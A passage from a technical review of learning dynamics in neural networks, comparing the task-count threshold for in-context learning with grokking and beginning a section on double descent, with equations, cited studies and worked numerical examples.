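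The researchers measured copying on sequences made entirely of new pairs. They measured memorizing on training items that had no match in the sequence, so the network could answer only from its weights.

The network had one attention layer, which lets the final item draw on information from the earlier ones, followed by a small feed-forward network that processes the result. With $C = 100$, networks memorized when $M$ was well below about 10,000 and copied when $M$ was well above that, with a sharp transition in between.

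### How memorizing slows copying

To explain the threshold, Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model that sums the outputs of two parts. The feed-forward part receives only the final item and recalls its label. The attention part compares the final item with the others and copies a label. They assumed the parts work independently, then tested the consequences on the original transformer.

Two numbers describe the attention part. The sharpness $a$ determines how strongly attention favors the matching item, and the gain $g$ determines how much the copied label affects the output. The matching item receives the share

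$$\frac{e^a}{e^a + C - 1}$$

of the attention. With $C = 100$, this is 1% at $a = 0$ and more than 99% at $a = 10$. Copying requires both $a$ and $g$ to be large, and both start near zero.

Early in training, the loss is approximately

$$L \approx L_{mem} - \frac{q}{C}\left(g\,e^{a} - \frac{k g^2}{2}\right)$$

where $L_{mem}$ is the loss of the memorizing part alone and $k$ is a number between 0 and 1. The quantity $q$ is the probability that the memorizing part gives to the wrong label, averaged over the training items. It starts at one half, because an untrained network is guessing, and falls toward zero as the network memorizes.

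Training by gradient descent changes each number in the direction that lowers the loss, which gives

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \frac{q}{C}\left(e^{a} - k g\right), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{q}{C}\, g\, e^{a}$$

The factor $q/C$ appears in both equations. A longer context slows copying because each item starts with a smaller share of the attention. Better memorizing also slows it because $q$, the learning signal for copying, shrinks as less error remains to correct. Because $a$ grows faster as $a$ and $g$ increase, copying makes almost no visible progress for a long time and then appears abruptly.

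At this stage, the attention part contributes so little to the loss that it does not affect how fast the network memorizes. But if the network memorizes every pair before it learns to copy, $q$ reaches zero, $a$ and $g$ stop changing, and the network never learns to copy.

### From two learning times to a threshold

Near the start of training, the term $kg$ is small enough to ignore. Dividing the first equation by the second then gives $dg/da = 1/g$, so if $g$ starts at zero and $a$ at $a_0$, $g = \sqrt{2(a - a_0)}$. Substituting this into the second equation and integrating over $a$ shows that copying appears at the time $t$ when

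$$C\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-a_0} = R_M(t), \qquad R_M(t) = 2\int_0^t q(t')\,dt'$$

The left side is the total learning signal that copying needs, and $R_M(t)$ is the signal accumulated by time $t$ when there are $M$ pairs. With unlimited pairs the network cannot memorize, so $q$ stays at one half and $R_M(t)$ equals $t$. The left side is therefore also $t_{ICL}$, the time copying takes without interference from memorizing. For $C = 100$ and $a_0 = 0$ it is about 251, in units that match training steps only up to an unknown constant.

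With a finite number of pairs, $q$ falls toward zero and $R_M(t)$ levels off at a ceiling, $R_M(\infty)$. Nguyen and Reddy interpret the ceiling as the time the network takes to memorize $M$ pairs. The condition for in-context learning is then

$$t_{ICL} < R_M(\infty)$$

They knew of no theory that says how the ceiling grows with $M$, so they measured it. They trained the feed-forward part alone on between 500 and 50,000 pairs and found that $R_M(\infty)$ grows roughly as $M^{0.7}$, which means that memorizing ten times as many pairs takes about five times as long. At the threshold the two times are equal, so

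$$(M^*)^{0.7} \propto C\,e^{-a_0}, \qquad M^* \propto C^{1/0.7}\,e^{-a_0/0.7}$$

Doubling the context length doubles the time copying takes. For memorizing to take twice as long too, $M$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1.43}$, or about 2.7.

Nguyen and Reddy then trained the original transformer with different values of $C$ and located the threshold for each. They measured an exponent of 1.41, close to the predicted 1.43. This is strong evidence, because the 0.7 came from networks that had no attention layer and saw no context. However, the theory does not predict the threshold itself, because one constant is unknown, and the 0.7 was measured on only one kind of network.

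They also checked the assumption that copying takes time in proportion to $C$. In about 100 runs for each context length, they drew new pairs at every step so that the network had nothing to memorize. The median time to reach 95% accuracy rose in proportion to $C$, and the same held for a two-layer transformer.

### Why runs near the threshold split into two outcomes

The starting sharpness $a_0$ appears in an exponent, so small random differences in $a_0$ between networks have large effects. Lowering $a_0$ by 0.1 lengthens $t_{ICL}$ by 11% and raises $M^*$ by 15%. Most networks learn to copy fairly early, and a few take much longer.

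Near the threshold, these differences determine whether a network learns to copy. The accumulated signal $R_M(t)$ rises steeply at first and then flattens. A network that needs less than the ceiling usually accumulates enough during the steep part and learns to copy early, while one that needs more never learns to. Only a network that needs an amount just below the ceiling would learn late. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with $M = 9{,}666$, for up to about 450,000 steps each, and found these two groups with few cases in between.

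Near the threshold, the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues instead gives the same blend of the memorizing and generalizing predictors for every run with the same $t$ and $M$, regardless of the random starting values. An average over many runs could look like such a blend even if each network mostly memorized or mostly generalized.

The mix of labels in each sequence also affects the threshold. When the labels are random, one of them usually appears slightly more often, and the final item is slightly more likely to have that label. This weak clue pushes $g$ above zero, which starts the growth of $a$. Nguyen and Reddy removed the clue by putting exactly equal numbers of each label in every sequence. As they had predicted, many networks then failed to learn copying, and the threshold rose greatly. Complexity is a difficult way to explain this result, since a stored list of pairs and a copying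 procedure should each be about as complex with balanced labels as with random ones.

### Room to memorize everything

In this experiment, networks above the task-count threshold learned to copy before they had memorized every pair, although they had the capacity to memorize them all. The feed-forward part could memorize 10,000 pairs almost perfectly, and the accumulated signal still leveled off at 50,000 pairs, about five times the threshold. This counts against the natural explanation that a network stores tasks until its capacity is full and then has to find a general rule.

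Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out capacity limits elsewhere. In their theory, if a network can never memorize everything, $q$ never reaches zero and copying eventually appears, however slowly. Very uneven data can have the same effect, because the network sees the rarest pairs too seldom to memorize them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes two separate thresholds, which explain why the transition can look like a race in some settings and a capacity limit in others.

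The result is less direct evidence against the explanation that training prefers the more efficient solution even when both fit. Weight decay can't be the source of that preference here, because the researchers used a weight decay of $10^{-10}$ and a learning rate of 0.01, which would shrink the weights by less than one part in a million over 450,000 steps.

Wurgaft and colleagues object to explanations that rely on a particular circuit. In their urn experiments, the general solution also appears and later fades, although the network never learns a matching circuit. A race can take place without such a circuit, but Nguyen and Reddy's equations describe only copying, and each new setting would need its own learning times.

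*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) works out the learning times for a different problem, in which each document in a collection comes from one of $M$ topics. A specialized solution that knows the individual topics has an extra loss of approximately

$$\frac{M V}{2 S C}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $S$ the number of training documents and $C$ the length of each. The numerator counts the probabilities the network has to learn, and $SC$ is the number of words it has seen. More topics therefore delay the specialized solution, and above a certain number of topics the in-context solution appears first and lasts for a while before giving way.

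The theory shows how closely a solution's complexity can be linked to how quickly it appears, but it uses an idealized statistical learner, so it does not show that networks trained by gradient descent behave this way. The specialized solution appears late because it has many values to learn, and the number of values is also a natural measure of its complexity. In this case, the race and the explanation based on complexity could describe the same process.

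### Grokking as delayed feature learning

In grokking, the general solution is the slower one to learn. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to the time a network takes to change its features, the quantities it computes from the input on the way to its answer.

A network trains lazily when its output changes a lot while its features barely change. Its output then stays close to

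$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the list of starting weights and the gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ describes how the output responds to small changes in them. The gradient stays fixed at its starting value, so the network behaves like a linear model with randomly chosen features. Such a model can often fit the training data, but it does well on new data only if the random features suit the rule. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the data. Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits the data lazily and learns useful features later.

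They tested this by training a two-layer network to learn the square of the input's component along one hidden direction, using plain gradient descent with no weight decay. The starting features made linear functions much easier to fit than squares, so the network first fit a nearly linear function. This lowered the training loss and raised the test loss. Later the hidden units turned toward the correct direction, and the test loss fell.

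The network grokked only when the number of examples lay within a certain range. With 50 examples it never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together. A lazy network needs a number of examples that grows as the square of the input dimension, while a network that learns features can succeed with a number roughly proportional to the dimension. Grokking is possible between these two amounts.

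Kumar and colleagues also controlled the delay directly by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A larger constant makes training lazier. In the one-layer transformer for modular addition that Nanda and colleagues had studied, a constant of 0.15 almost eliminated the delay. A small constant also removed the delay that earlier researchers had created in handwritten digit recognition by starting with large weights. The starting weights were still just as large, which suggests that they had caused the delay by making training lazy.

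Whether a network groks also depends on how well its starting features suit the rule. The researchers ranked possible sets of labels from best to worst suited to those features. The network learned the top-ranked set immediately, grokked on the 70th and never generalized on the 100th. *Position* (2025), which covers related models, describes grokking as the result of a poor starting point that makes training lazy. It recommends smaller starting weights or larger targets, which remove the delay.

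Kumar and colleagues conclude that the transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary. When they trained the transformer from Nanda and colleagues' study with its usual optimizer and weight decay, it soon stopped behaving like a linear model but still grokked.

### Two proofs of delayed generalization

*To Grok Grokking* trains a ridge regression model by gradient descent with weight decay, whereas earlier ridge regression served as the general solution to the regression tasks. The model's output is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights, so the model cannot learn new features.

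When there are more features than examples, the training data determine only part of the weight vector. The rest doesn't affect predictions for the training examples but distorts predictions for new inputs. Gradient descent quickly corrects the part that the data determine. The other part stays near its random starting values, and only weight decay reduces it.

In the simplest case, where the right answer is always zero, each step multiplies the first part by a factor of at most $1 - r(\mu + \lambda)$ and the second by exactly

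$$1 - r\lambda$$

where $r$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ measures how strongly the examples constrain the weights they determine. If $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\mu$, the first part shrinks far sooner. In the standard experiment, with 100 examples, 1,000 features, $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the second part takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

The paper proves that, with enough examples and features and a small enough $\lambda$, the model first fits the training data, then performs poorly on new data for a long time, and finally generalizes. The delay grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$. Without weight decay, the second part would never shrink. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives a similar dependence on learning rate and weight decay in other linear models, and finds that the delay in modular addition follows it.

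The model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* groks without any weight decay. Each example has one faint feature of size $\varepsilon$, whose sign always matches the label, and $d$ noise features unrelated to the label. The output is

$$f(x) = u\,v\,x_1 + w\cdot z$$

where $x_1$ is the faint feature, $z$ is the list of noise features, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are weights. The noise weights $w$ quickly fit chance correlations between the noise and the training labels. The useful feature develops slowly, because its signal is faint and because $u$ and $v$ each change at a rate that depends on the other, so both grow slowly while they are small. The same kind of slow start delays copying in Nguyen and Reddy's model.

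If there are $n$ examples and $d$ is a fixed fraction of $n$ below 1, the basic time scale of the delay is

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon\,(1 - d/n)}$$

With 400 examples, 360 noise features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 500 units of training time. The full delay also depends on the starting weights and on the test accuracy required. In simulations with these values and no weight decay, test accuracy eventually reached 100%.

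In this model, weight decay works against the general solution because a faint feature needs large weights to have much effect. The useful feature's contribution should reach 1, but it settles at the larger of zero and $1 - \lambda/(\varepsilon(1 - d/n))$. With the numbers above, $\lambda = 0.0001$ gives a contribution of 0.9, which is enough for 95% test accuracy. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the contribution is zero, and the model never generalizes.

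These proofs establish that different learning speeds are enough to produce grokking, but the slow part has a different cause in each. The ridge model learns no features and needs weight decay, which the noise model does not. In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal (2026) propose another cause, which is that the general solution to modular addition occupies a steep, narrow region that a common optimizer cannot enter until the noise in its updates has built up. Their evidence comes from a single small network design.

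### What this means for the cost account

Kumar and colleagues agree with Varma and colleagues that grokking requires a network that can form both a memorizing and a general solution, and that memorizing must dominate early. They reject the condition that the general solution needs smaller weights. Their counterexample is a two-layer network, trained without weight decay on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, that grokked while its weight norm increased.

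This shows that grokking does not require a shrinking weight norm. It is weaker evidence against the theory of Varma and colleagues, which they developed for cross-entropy training with weight decay. Without weight decay, nothing pushes either solution toward its smallest norm, so we can't tell from a rising norm which solution is more efficient in their sense.

Weight decay, where present, often strongly affects grokking. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs of modular addition at each of eight weight decay strengths. None grokked at $\lambda = 0.01$ or below. All grokked at the four strengths from 0.1 to 1, and the average time to grok fell from 12,700 steps to 2,100 as $\lambda$ increased over that range. Only three runs grokked at $\lambda = 2$, and none at 5. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) identifies weight decay as the main influence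 on whether and when networks grok, and reports that generalization begins at a consistent weight norm.

In Kumar and colleagues' interpretation of such results, weight decay speeds up grokking by pushing the network out of lazy training. In their transformer experiment, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising the output multiplier from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. The cost account does not predict the multiplier's effect without an added claim about how the multiplier changes learning speed.

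Numerical errors may be another reason why grokking often fails without weight decay. The network's scores grow as cross-entropy training continues, and *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) shows that the resulting rounding errors can eventually stop learning. On this account, weight decay helps mainly by keeping the scores small enough to avoid these errors. This could also help explain why some networks grok without weight decay when trained on squared error, which does not reward ever-larger scores.

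The cost account could use a different measure of size. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) replaced the penalty on squared weights with a penalty on their absolute values. The network still grokked on modular addition, while the usual weight norm rose. A broader measure of size would cover this case, but it would also make the account harder to refute unless researchers chose the measure before running the experiment.

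Ungrokking is the strongest objection to the race view. In ungrokking, a network that has already learned a general solution abandons it when its training set shrinks. A theory about which solution is learned first cannot explain this. The race view must also include some pressure that continues after training accuracy reaches 100%, and weight decay provides it.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two views for training with weight decay. The network first moves quickly to a solution that fits the data, then drifts slowly among equally good fits toward one with smaller weights. Weight decay sets the direction of this drift, and its slow speed explains the delay. Leon (2026) reviews the field in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* and suggests that many competing explanations may describe the same process at different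 levels, but notes that nobody has yet unified them.

### Why the general solution is sometimes slow and sometimes quick

When Nguyen and Reddy's network is trained on a few thousand item-label pairs, well below the threshold, it memorizes them and never learns to copy. A network trained on a similar number of modular addition examples also memorizes them first, but later learns the general solution.

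The noise model suggests a reason. If the noise features outnumber the examples, they can fit every training label exactly, leaving no error to drive the useful feature. Without weight decay, test accuracy then ends at chance. With fewer noise features than examples, training accuracy can be high early, but some loss remains and slowly strengthens the useful feature. This matches Nguyen and Reddy's condition that copying eventually appears if the learning signal never reaches zero. Modular addition networks may grok because memorizing leaves some loss or because weight decay separately drives the change.

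That explains why the general solution can still arrive late, but not why it is slow. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, the time that copying needs depends on the context length and the starting weights, and the number of tasks affects only how fast memorizing removes the signal. In grokking, the time to generalize depends steeply on the number of examples, even though the network memorizes them quickly however many there are. More examples therefore seem to speed up the general solution itself, whereas more tasks mainly slow down memorizing.

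Each setting has a partial answer. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, models with fixed features learn simple statistics of the training tasks before more detailed ones. With many training tasks, the average and spread of the task vectors already resemble those of the whole family, so a solution based on them would work on new tasks. Memorizing would come later because it needs the finer statistics that reveal individual vectors. For grokking, Kumar and colleagues point to poor starting features, which let a network fit modular sums but not generalize.

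A shared explanation might be that a general solution comes first when the starting features already suit it and late when the network has to build new ones. Kumar and colleagues measure this suitability with a score that they say applies to any task. To test this, researchers would need to calculate the score for networks that learn many regression tasks and check whether it predicts which solution appears first. Copying is hard to explain this way, because the network has to build its attention from almost nothing, yet copying comes first when there are enough tasks.

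## The case that the two transitions differ in kind

The explanations based on efficiency and on learning speed both treat grokking and the task-count threshold as a competition between a memorizing and a general solution. The two transitions may still differ in kind, because the training data favor memorization in only one of them. In modular addition, a table of stored answers and the trigonometric procedure give the same answer on every training example, so the data favor neither. In regression with a fixed list of tasks, the memorizing solution fits the data better, so a network that solves new tasks has a higher training loss than it could have reached.

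### The size of the loss gap

In the regression experiment, the averaging predictor has the lowest possible training loss. For squared error, the extra loss of any other predictor has an exact form. If $f^*$ is the best predictor and $f$ is another one,

$$E\big[(f-y)^2\big] - E\big[(f^*-y)^2\big] = E\big[(f-f^*)^2\big]$$

where $E$ is the average over the training tasks, inputs and noise. To see why, write $f-y$ as $(f-f^*)+(f^*-y)$ and expand the square. The cross term averages to zero because $f^*$ is the mean value of $y$ given the examples so far.

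When $f$ is ridge regression, the right-hand side is the loss gap $\Delta(M)$, which is $\Delta L(M)$ in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. It is the average squared difference between the two predictors' answers on the training tasks, so it shrinks as their answers converge but stays above zero for any finite $M$.

Above the threshold, the networks of Raventós and colleagues incurred this extra loss, whereas a network that switches to the general solution in modular addition keeps its training accuracy.

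### How the gap ties the threshold to weight decay

The consequence follows from the usual training objective, the loss plus $\lambda/2$ times the squared weight norm. Let $S_{mem}$ and $S_{gen}$ be the squared norms that the two solutions need. The general solution has the lower total when

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(S_{mem} - S_{gen}) > \Delta(M)$$

so the penalty it saves has to exceed the training loss it gives up. If the gap is zero, the condition reduces to $S_{mem} > S_{gen}$ and $\lambda$ drops out. This is the situation in the theory of Varma and colleagues, where $n_{crit}$ does not depend on the strength of weight decay. If there is a gap, $\lambda$ stays in the condition and the threshold moves with it.

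Suppose, using invented numbers, that the general solution has a squared norm of 100 whatever the number of tasks, the memorizing solution has a squared norm of $M$, and the memorizing solution's training loss is lower by $10/M$. With a weight penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the squared norm, the general solution has the lower total loss when $M(M-100) > 20/\lambda$.

| Weight decay, $\lambda$ | Threshold with a gap of $10/M$ | Threshold with no gap |
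|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.01 | about 117 | 100 |
| 0.1 | about 102 | 100 |

At $\lambda = 0.001$ and 200 tasks, for instance, the saved penalty is $0.0005 \times 100 = 0.05$, which equals the gap of $10/200$. Without weight decay, the memorizing solution has the lower total for every $M$ and there is no threshold, unless the gap is zero, in which case the two solutions tie.

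Raventós and colleagues found a lower threshold with stronger weight decay, as in the example. They also found a threshold without any weight decay, so something else must be able to outweigh the gap, and they suggest that training has an implicit preference. By the same argument, the threshold depends on the strength of any such preference as long as there is a gap.

The inequality treats the two norms as fixed, but a real network can shrink its weights as $\lambda$ rises and fit the data slightly less well. It also assumes that training finds whichever solution has the lower total, which may not hold. Raventós and colleagues measured the loss at points between the weights of different trained networks and found high barriers between those trained on fewer than $2^{13}$ tasks and those trained on unlimited tasks. A network that has settled into one kind of solution may therefore be unable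 to reach the other.

### Gaps without tasks, and tasks without gaps

A loss gap can also arise when there is only one task. If the training labels contain random errors, a network that stores every label can reproduce them, but the true rule cannot. The gap then equals the loss that the errors cause. If, again with invented numbers, the gap is 0.05 and the squared norms are 100 for the rule and $n$ for the network that stores the labels, the threshold is 200 examples at $\lambda = 0.001$ and 110 at $\lambda = 0.01$. It therefore depends on weight decay much as the threshold for tasks does. Unlike the gap in the task case, however, a gap caused by label errors does not shrink as the dataset grows.

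Conversely, Nguyen and Reddy's experiment has a task-count threshold but essentially no gap. Each training sequence contains a labeled copy of the final item, so a network can answer every sequence correctly either by copying the label or by storing all the item-label pairs. In regression, by contrast, storing the tasks lowers the loss because 16 noisy examples leave some uncertainty about the current vector, and a list of candidates reduces it.

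The loss gap therefore distinguishes the two standard experiments, modular addition and regression, but it does not distinguish examples from tasks in general. The gap depends on whether the training problem leaves uncertainty that memorization could remove.

### Tasks as samples one level up

Defenders of a common explanation reply more broadly that the $M$ regression vectors are a sample from a larger distribution, just as training examples are a sample from all possible inputs. A predictor that does well on the sample and badly on everything else has overfit, and the loss gap measures by how much.

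*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) develops this idea into a formal theory. The learner's environment is a probability distribution over related tasks. The learner draws $M$ tasks, sees $n$ examples of each, and chooses a single set of candidate rules for all of them, such as every function that a network can compute from a particular set of features. The choice is good if the set contains good rules for new tasks from the same environment. In an experiment Baxter cites, researchers trained a similarity measure on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

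His main theorem requires enough of both quantities:

$$M \ge \frac{256}{\tau^2}\log\frac{8A}{\delta}, \qquad n \ge \frac{256}{M\tau^2}\log\frac{8A_M}{\delta}$$

and each must also be at least $64/\tau^2$. $A$ measures how many meaningfully different sets of rules the learner can choose from, and $A_M$ measures how many different ways it has to fit $M$ tasks at once with a single shared set. If both conditions hold, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss on new tasks exceeds the loss on the training tasks by at most $\tau$, whichever set the learner chooses.

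For networks that learn shared features, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to

$$a + \frac{b}{M}$$

where $a$ is the number needed when the right features are already known and $b$ measures the complexity of the possible features. With invented values of 10 for $a$ and 1,000 for $b$, one task needs about 1,010 examples, ten tasks need 110 each and a hundred need 20 each. Extra tasks can thus replace examples in learning what the tasks have in common, but not in learning what is peculiar to each one.

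The theory makes the analogy between tasks and examples exact, but it doesn't explain the threshold. Its guarantee covers every predictor the learner could choose, including the worst. At the regression threshold, the averaging predictor still fits the training tasks best but does much worse than ridge regression on new ones. If the network could have represented that predictor, 32,768 tasks were too few for the guarantee to hold, yet the network generalized.

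Single-task learning has the same difficulty. The number of samples does not guarantee that networks able to fit random labels, as those of Varma and colleagues did, will generalize on modular addition. In both single-task and multi-task learning, the number of samples does not determine which of several well-fitting solutions training selects. Baxter analyzes how many samples a learner needs, but not how it searches for a solution.

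### Enough examples to fix a representation

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, give a reason why grokking needs a minimum number of examples that does not depend on cost. In their toy network, each number $k$ has an adjustable vector $E_k$, which is the network's representation of that number. The network adds the vectors of two numbers and passes the result to a second part, the decoder, which gives the answer. Suppose the network has learned from training that 6 + 8 is 14. If its vectors satisfy

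$$E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8$$

the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 and answers 14, even if that sum was missing from the training set.

Liu and colleagues then consider an ideal network, which fits its training data perfectly and whose decoder gives different answers to different inputs. In such a network, the vectors must satisfy an equation of this kind for every two training sums with the same total. With enough equations, the vectors must lie evenly spaced along a line, $E_k = a + kb$, where the starting point $a$ and the step $b$ remain free. With fewer equations, many other arrangements also satisfy them, and most give wrong answers to new sums.

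For the numbers 0 to 9 there are 55 different sums, counting $i + j$ and $j + i$ as one. The theory predicts a sharp rise in the chance that a random training set determines the line when the set contains about 40% of these sums, or 22. In trained networks, the time taken to form the line changed sharply at about the same fraction.

The theory also explains why grokking time depends so steeply on $n$, a question Varma and colleagues had left open. The rate at which the vectors approach the line is usually zero below the critical size and increases with $n$ above it, so the time to generalize grows very long as $n$ falls toward the critical size. The predicted times match those of trained networks only in general trend.

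The choice of examples matters as well as their number. The equations imply that ten sums are enough to fix the line if they are the five that total 8 and the five that total 9, although the network would still need to see every other total once to learn its label. The 45 sums that do not involve 0 leave the vector for 0 completely undetermined.

This account strengthens the case for a difference in kind. In modular addition, each extra example can rule out some wrong arrangements, whereas in regression, extra tasks only reduce the advantage of the list of stored vectors, which remains the best fit to the training data for any finite $M$.

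But the result depends on the assumption about the decoder. A flexible decoder can learn to give the same answer to many unrelated inputs, and then the vectors need no structure. Liu and colleagues observed this when they trained on 45 of the 55 sums, far above the critical size, and varied the learning rates of the decoder and the vectors. When the decoder learned fast and the vectors slowly, the network memorized the training sums and failed on the rest. Enough data makes the general solution identifiable, but the relative speeds of learning still determine whether the network finds it.

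The theory also does not explain ungrokking. Evenly spaced vectors still satisfy every equation in a smaller dataset, so removing examples does not by itself move the network away from them. A pressure such as weight decay has to do that. The need for data to find a representation and the pressure against keeping it may therefore set two separate thresholds. This would fit Varma and colleagues' finding that networks need more examples to reach a given test accuracy than to keep it after grokking.

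### Which tasks a network sees

If tasks are samples, a badly chosen set of tasks should do as much harm as a set of sums that leaves out 0. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested how much the choice matters by training transformers on regression tasks. Each task was a unit vector in ten dimensions, or a point on a sphere. Training tasks came from a cap around a fixed pole, and the angle $\phi$ from the pole to the edge of the cap ranged from 15° to 180°, the whole sphere. The researchers then tested the transformers on narrow bands of tasks at different distances from the pole.

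With caps of up to about 120°, the networks solved new tasks inside the cap but failed on tasks far outside it. With wider caps, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks nearly opposite the pole, which for a cap of 135° were at least 40° from the nearest possible training task. The best possible predictor for the training distribution would give no probability to tasks outside the cap, so the networks trained on wider caps generalized further than that predictor would.

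A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, which makes the result less dramatic than the angle suggests. In three dimensions the cap covers only 75%, and Goddard and colleagues still found the transition at about the same angle. Adding layers to the network did not move the transition either. By contrast, the number of tasks that Raventós and colleagues needed rose with the dimension.

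The researchers also varied the width of the cap and the number of tasks together, in 480 networks trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. The networks fell into three groups:

- Some failed on new tasks both inside and outside the cap.
- Some solved new tasks inside the cap only.
- Some solved new tasks everywhere.

For tasks outside the cap, the boundary ran diagonally across the range, so a wider spread of tasks could partly make up for a smaller number. With very few tasks spread over a wide cap, results were poor even inside the cap. A threshold number of tasks is therefore meaningful only if the distribution they come from is also given.

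The result only partly supports the analogy between tasks and samples. It matches the case of the missing 0, since coverage matters for tasks as it does for examples. But Baxter's guarantee applies only to new tasks from the environment that supplied the training tasks, and here networks succeeded on tasks outside it.

The result also fits poorly with the idea that memorizing eventually takes too much storage. A solution specialized to a cap stores only the direction of the pole and an angle, which take no more room for a wide cap than for a narrow one. But the advantage of specializing shrinks as the cap widens, because knowing that a task lies in a very wide cap reveals little about it. Goddard and colleagues found that, when the context was short, networks trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares, a standard method that assumes nothing about the task.

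A shrinking loss gap would therefore explain the transition better than a rising cost. It could also explain why adding random noise to the targets moved the transition from about 120° to about 135°, since noise makes prior knowledge of the task useful for longer. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly, for example by computing the gap at each angle and comparing it with the angle where networks change.

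### Several mechanisms under one name

Any comparison with the task-count threshold also depends on what counts as grokking. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) argue in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* that the term may cover several distinct phenomena that look alike. The mechanism they propose involves no memorizing solution.

In one experiment, three-layer networks that can compute only linear functions were trained on data with two features to learn. With weight decay, the training objective has several separate low points, which differ in how many features the network has learned. A network at a poor low point can leave it only when randomness in the training steps pushes it over the surrounding barrier.

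Networks with random starting weights learned both features within about 10 passes through the data. A network started at the low point with only one feature stayed there for about 5,500 passes, then suddenly learned the second. The time to escape varied with the learning rate as the theory of barrier crossing predicts. In another run, with only 25 training examples, the error on new data stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 passes and then fell sharply. The network was too simple to store its noisy examples, so this fall could not have been a move from memorizing to generalizing.

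Ersoy and Wiesner chose starting weights that put their networks in the trap. Their experiments show that escaping a trap can produce a curve like that of grokking, but not that this happens in modular addition, where networks start from random weights.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* shows that two causes of delay can occur even within one model. In its model of a faint useful feature among noise features, test accuracy depends only on the ratio

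$$\frac{\theta}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\theta$ is the contribution of the useful feature and $\lVert w\rVert$ is the size of the noise weights. With 360 noise features and 400 examples, accuracy is late because $\theta$ grows slowly. With 395 noise features, $\theta$ can approach its final value while the noise weights are still fading, and this second delay holds accuracy down for longer. The accuracy curve alone does not reveal which delay is responsible.

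In the same model, the loss gap reverses when there are fewer noise features than examples. The noise features then cannot fit every label, so the general solution has the lower training loss. With 360 noise features and 400 examples, relying on noise alone leaves a loss of about 0.05. Using the useful feature fully removes that loss but adds a weight penalty of $\lambda/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feature. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.01 when $\lambda$ is 0.0001, and the general solution has the lower total loss. When $\lambda$ is 0.001, the penalty is 0.1, which exceeds the loss it removes, so the model fails to generalize at that value of $\lambda$.

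Stronger weight decay therefore affects the choice between solutions differently in each setting. In regression, where memorizing fits the data better, it favors the general solution. In modular addition, where both solutions fit equally well, its strength should not affect which has the lower total. In the noise model, it works against the general solution. By this measure, the noise model and modular addition, both standard cases of grokking, differ as much as modular addition and regression do.

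## Where double descent fits

In both grokking and double descent, performance on new data recovers after a period of overfitting, and several groups have proposed a common cause. Whether these proposals hold depends on why test error rises in the middle of a double descent curve. In the simplest case, the rise comes from noise in the training data, and no general solution replaces a memorizing one.

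### Three routes to the same peak

The standard results date from 2018 and 2019. Belkin and colleagues varied model size and found double descent in decision trees, two-layer neural networks and linear models with random features. But *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the pattern back at least to work by Opper in the 1990s.

Nakkiran and colleagues then reported a result for each of the three axes:

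- **Model size.** They trained versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 15% of the training images wrong labels. As the layers became wider, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which the network could just fit the training set, and fell again.
- **Training time.** With 20% wrong labels, a large ResNet-18 went through the same sequence during a single run. Medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the training set, only got worse after their best point, so stopping early was best for them.
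- **Number of examples.** Transformers of certain sizes translated German into English worse after training on 18,000 samples than after training on 4,000.

"Deep Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al., 2019) connects double descent in network size, training time and training set size through effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error. A larger network or a longer run raises this complexity. The paper conjectures that test error peaks when it is about equal to the number of training examples, $n$, whichever of the three is varied. The conjecture is informal because Nakkiran et al. chose the cutoff for "nearly zero" by judgment and could not say how wide the range around the peak should be.

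Wrong labels make the peak much stronger but are not always necessary. ResNet-18 showed a peak over model size on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, without any added label errors. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the peak as an edge case that suitable regularization removes and that generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

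### Why the error peaks

A model with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose the true weight is 1 and the only training example has an input of 0.01. Its target should be 0.01, but noise raises it to 0.11. To fit this example exactly, the model needs a weight of 11, which is wrong by 10.

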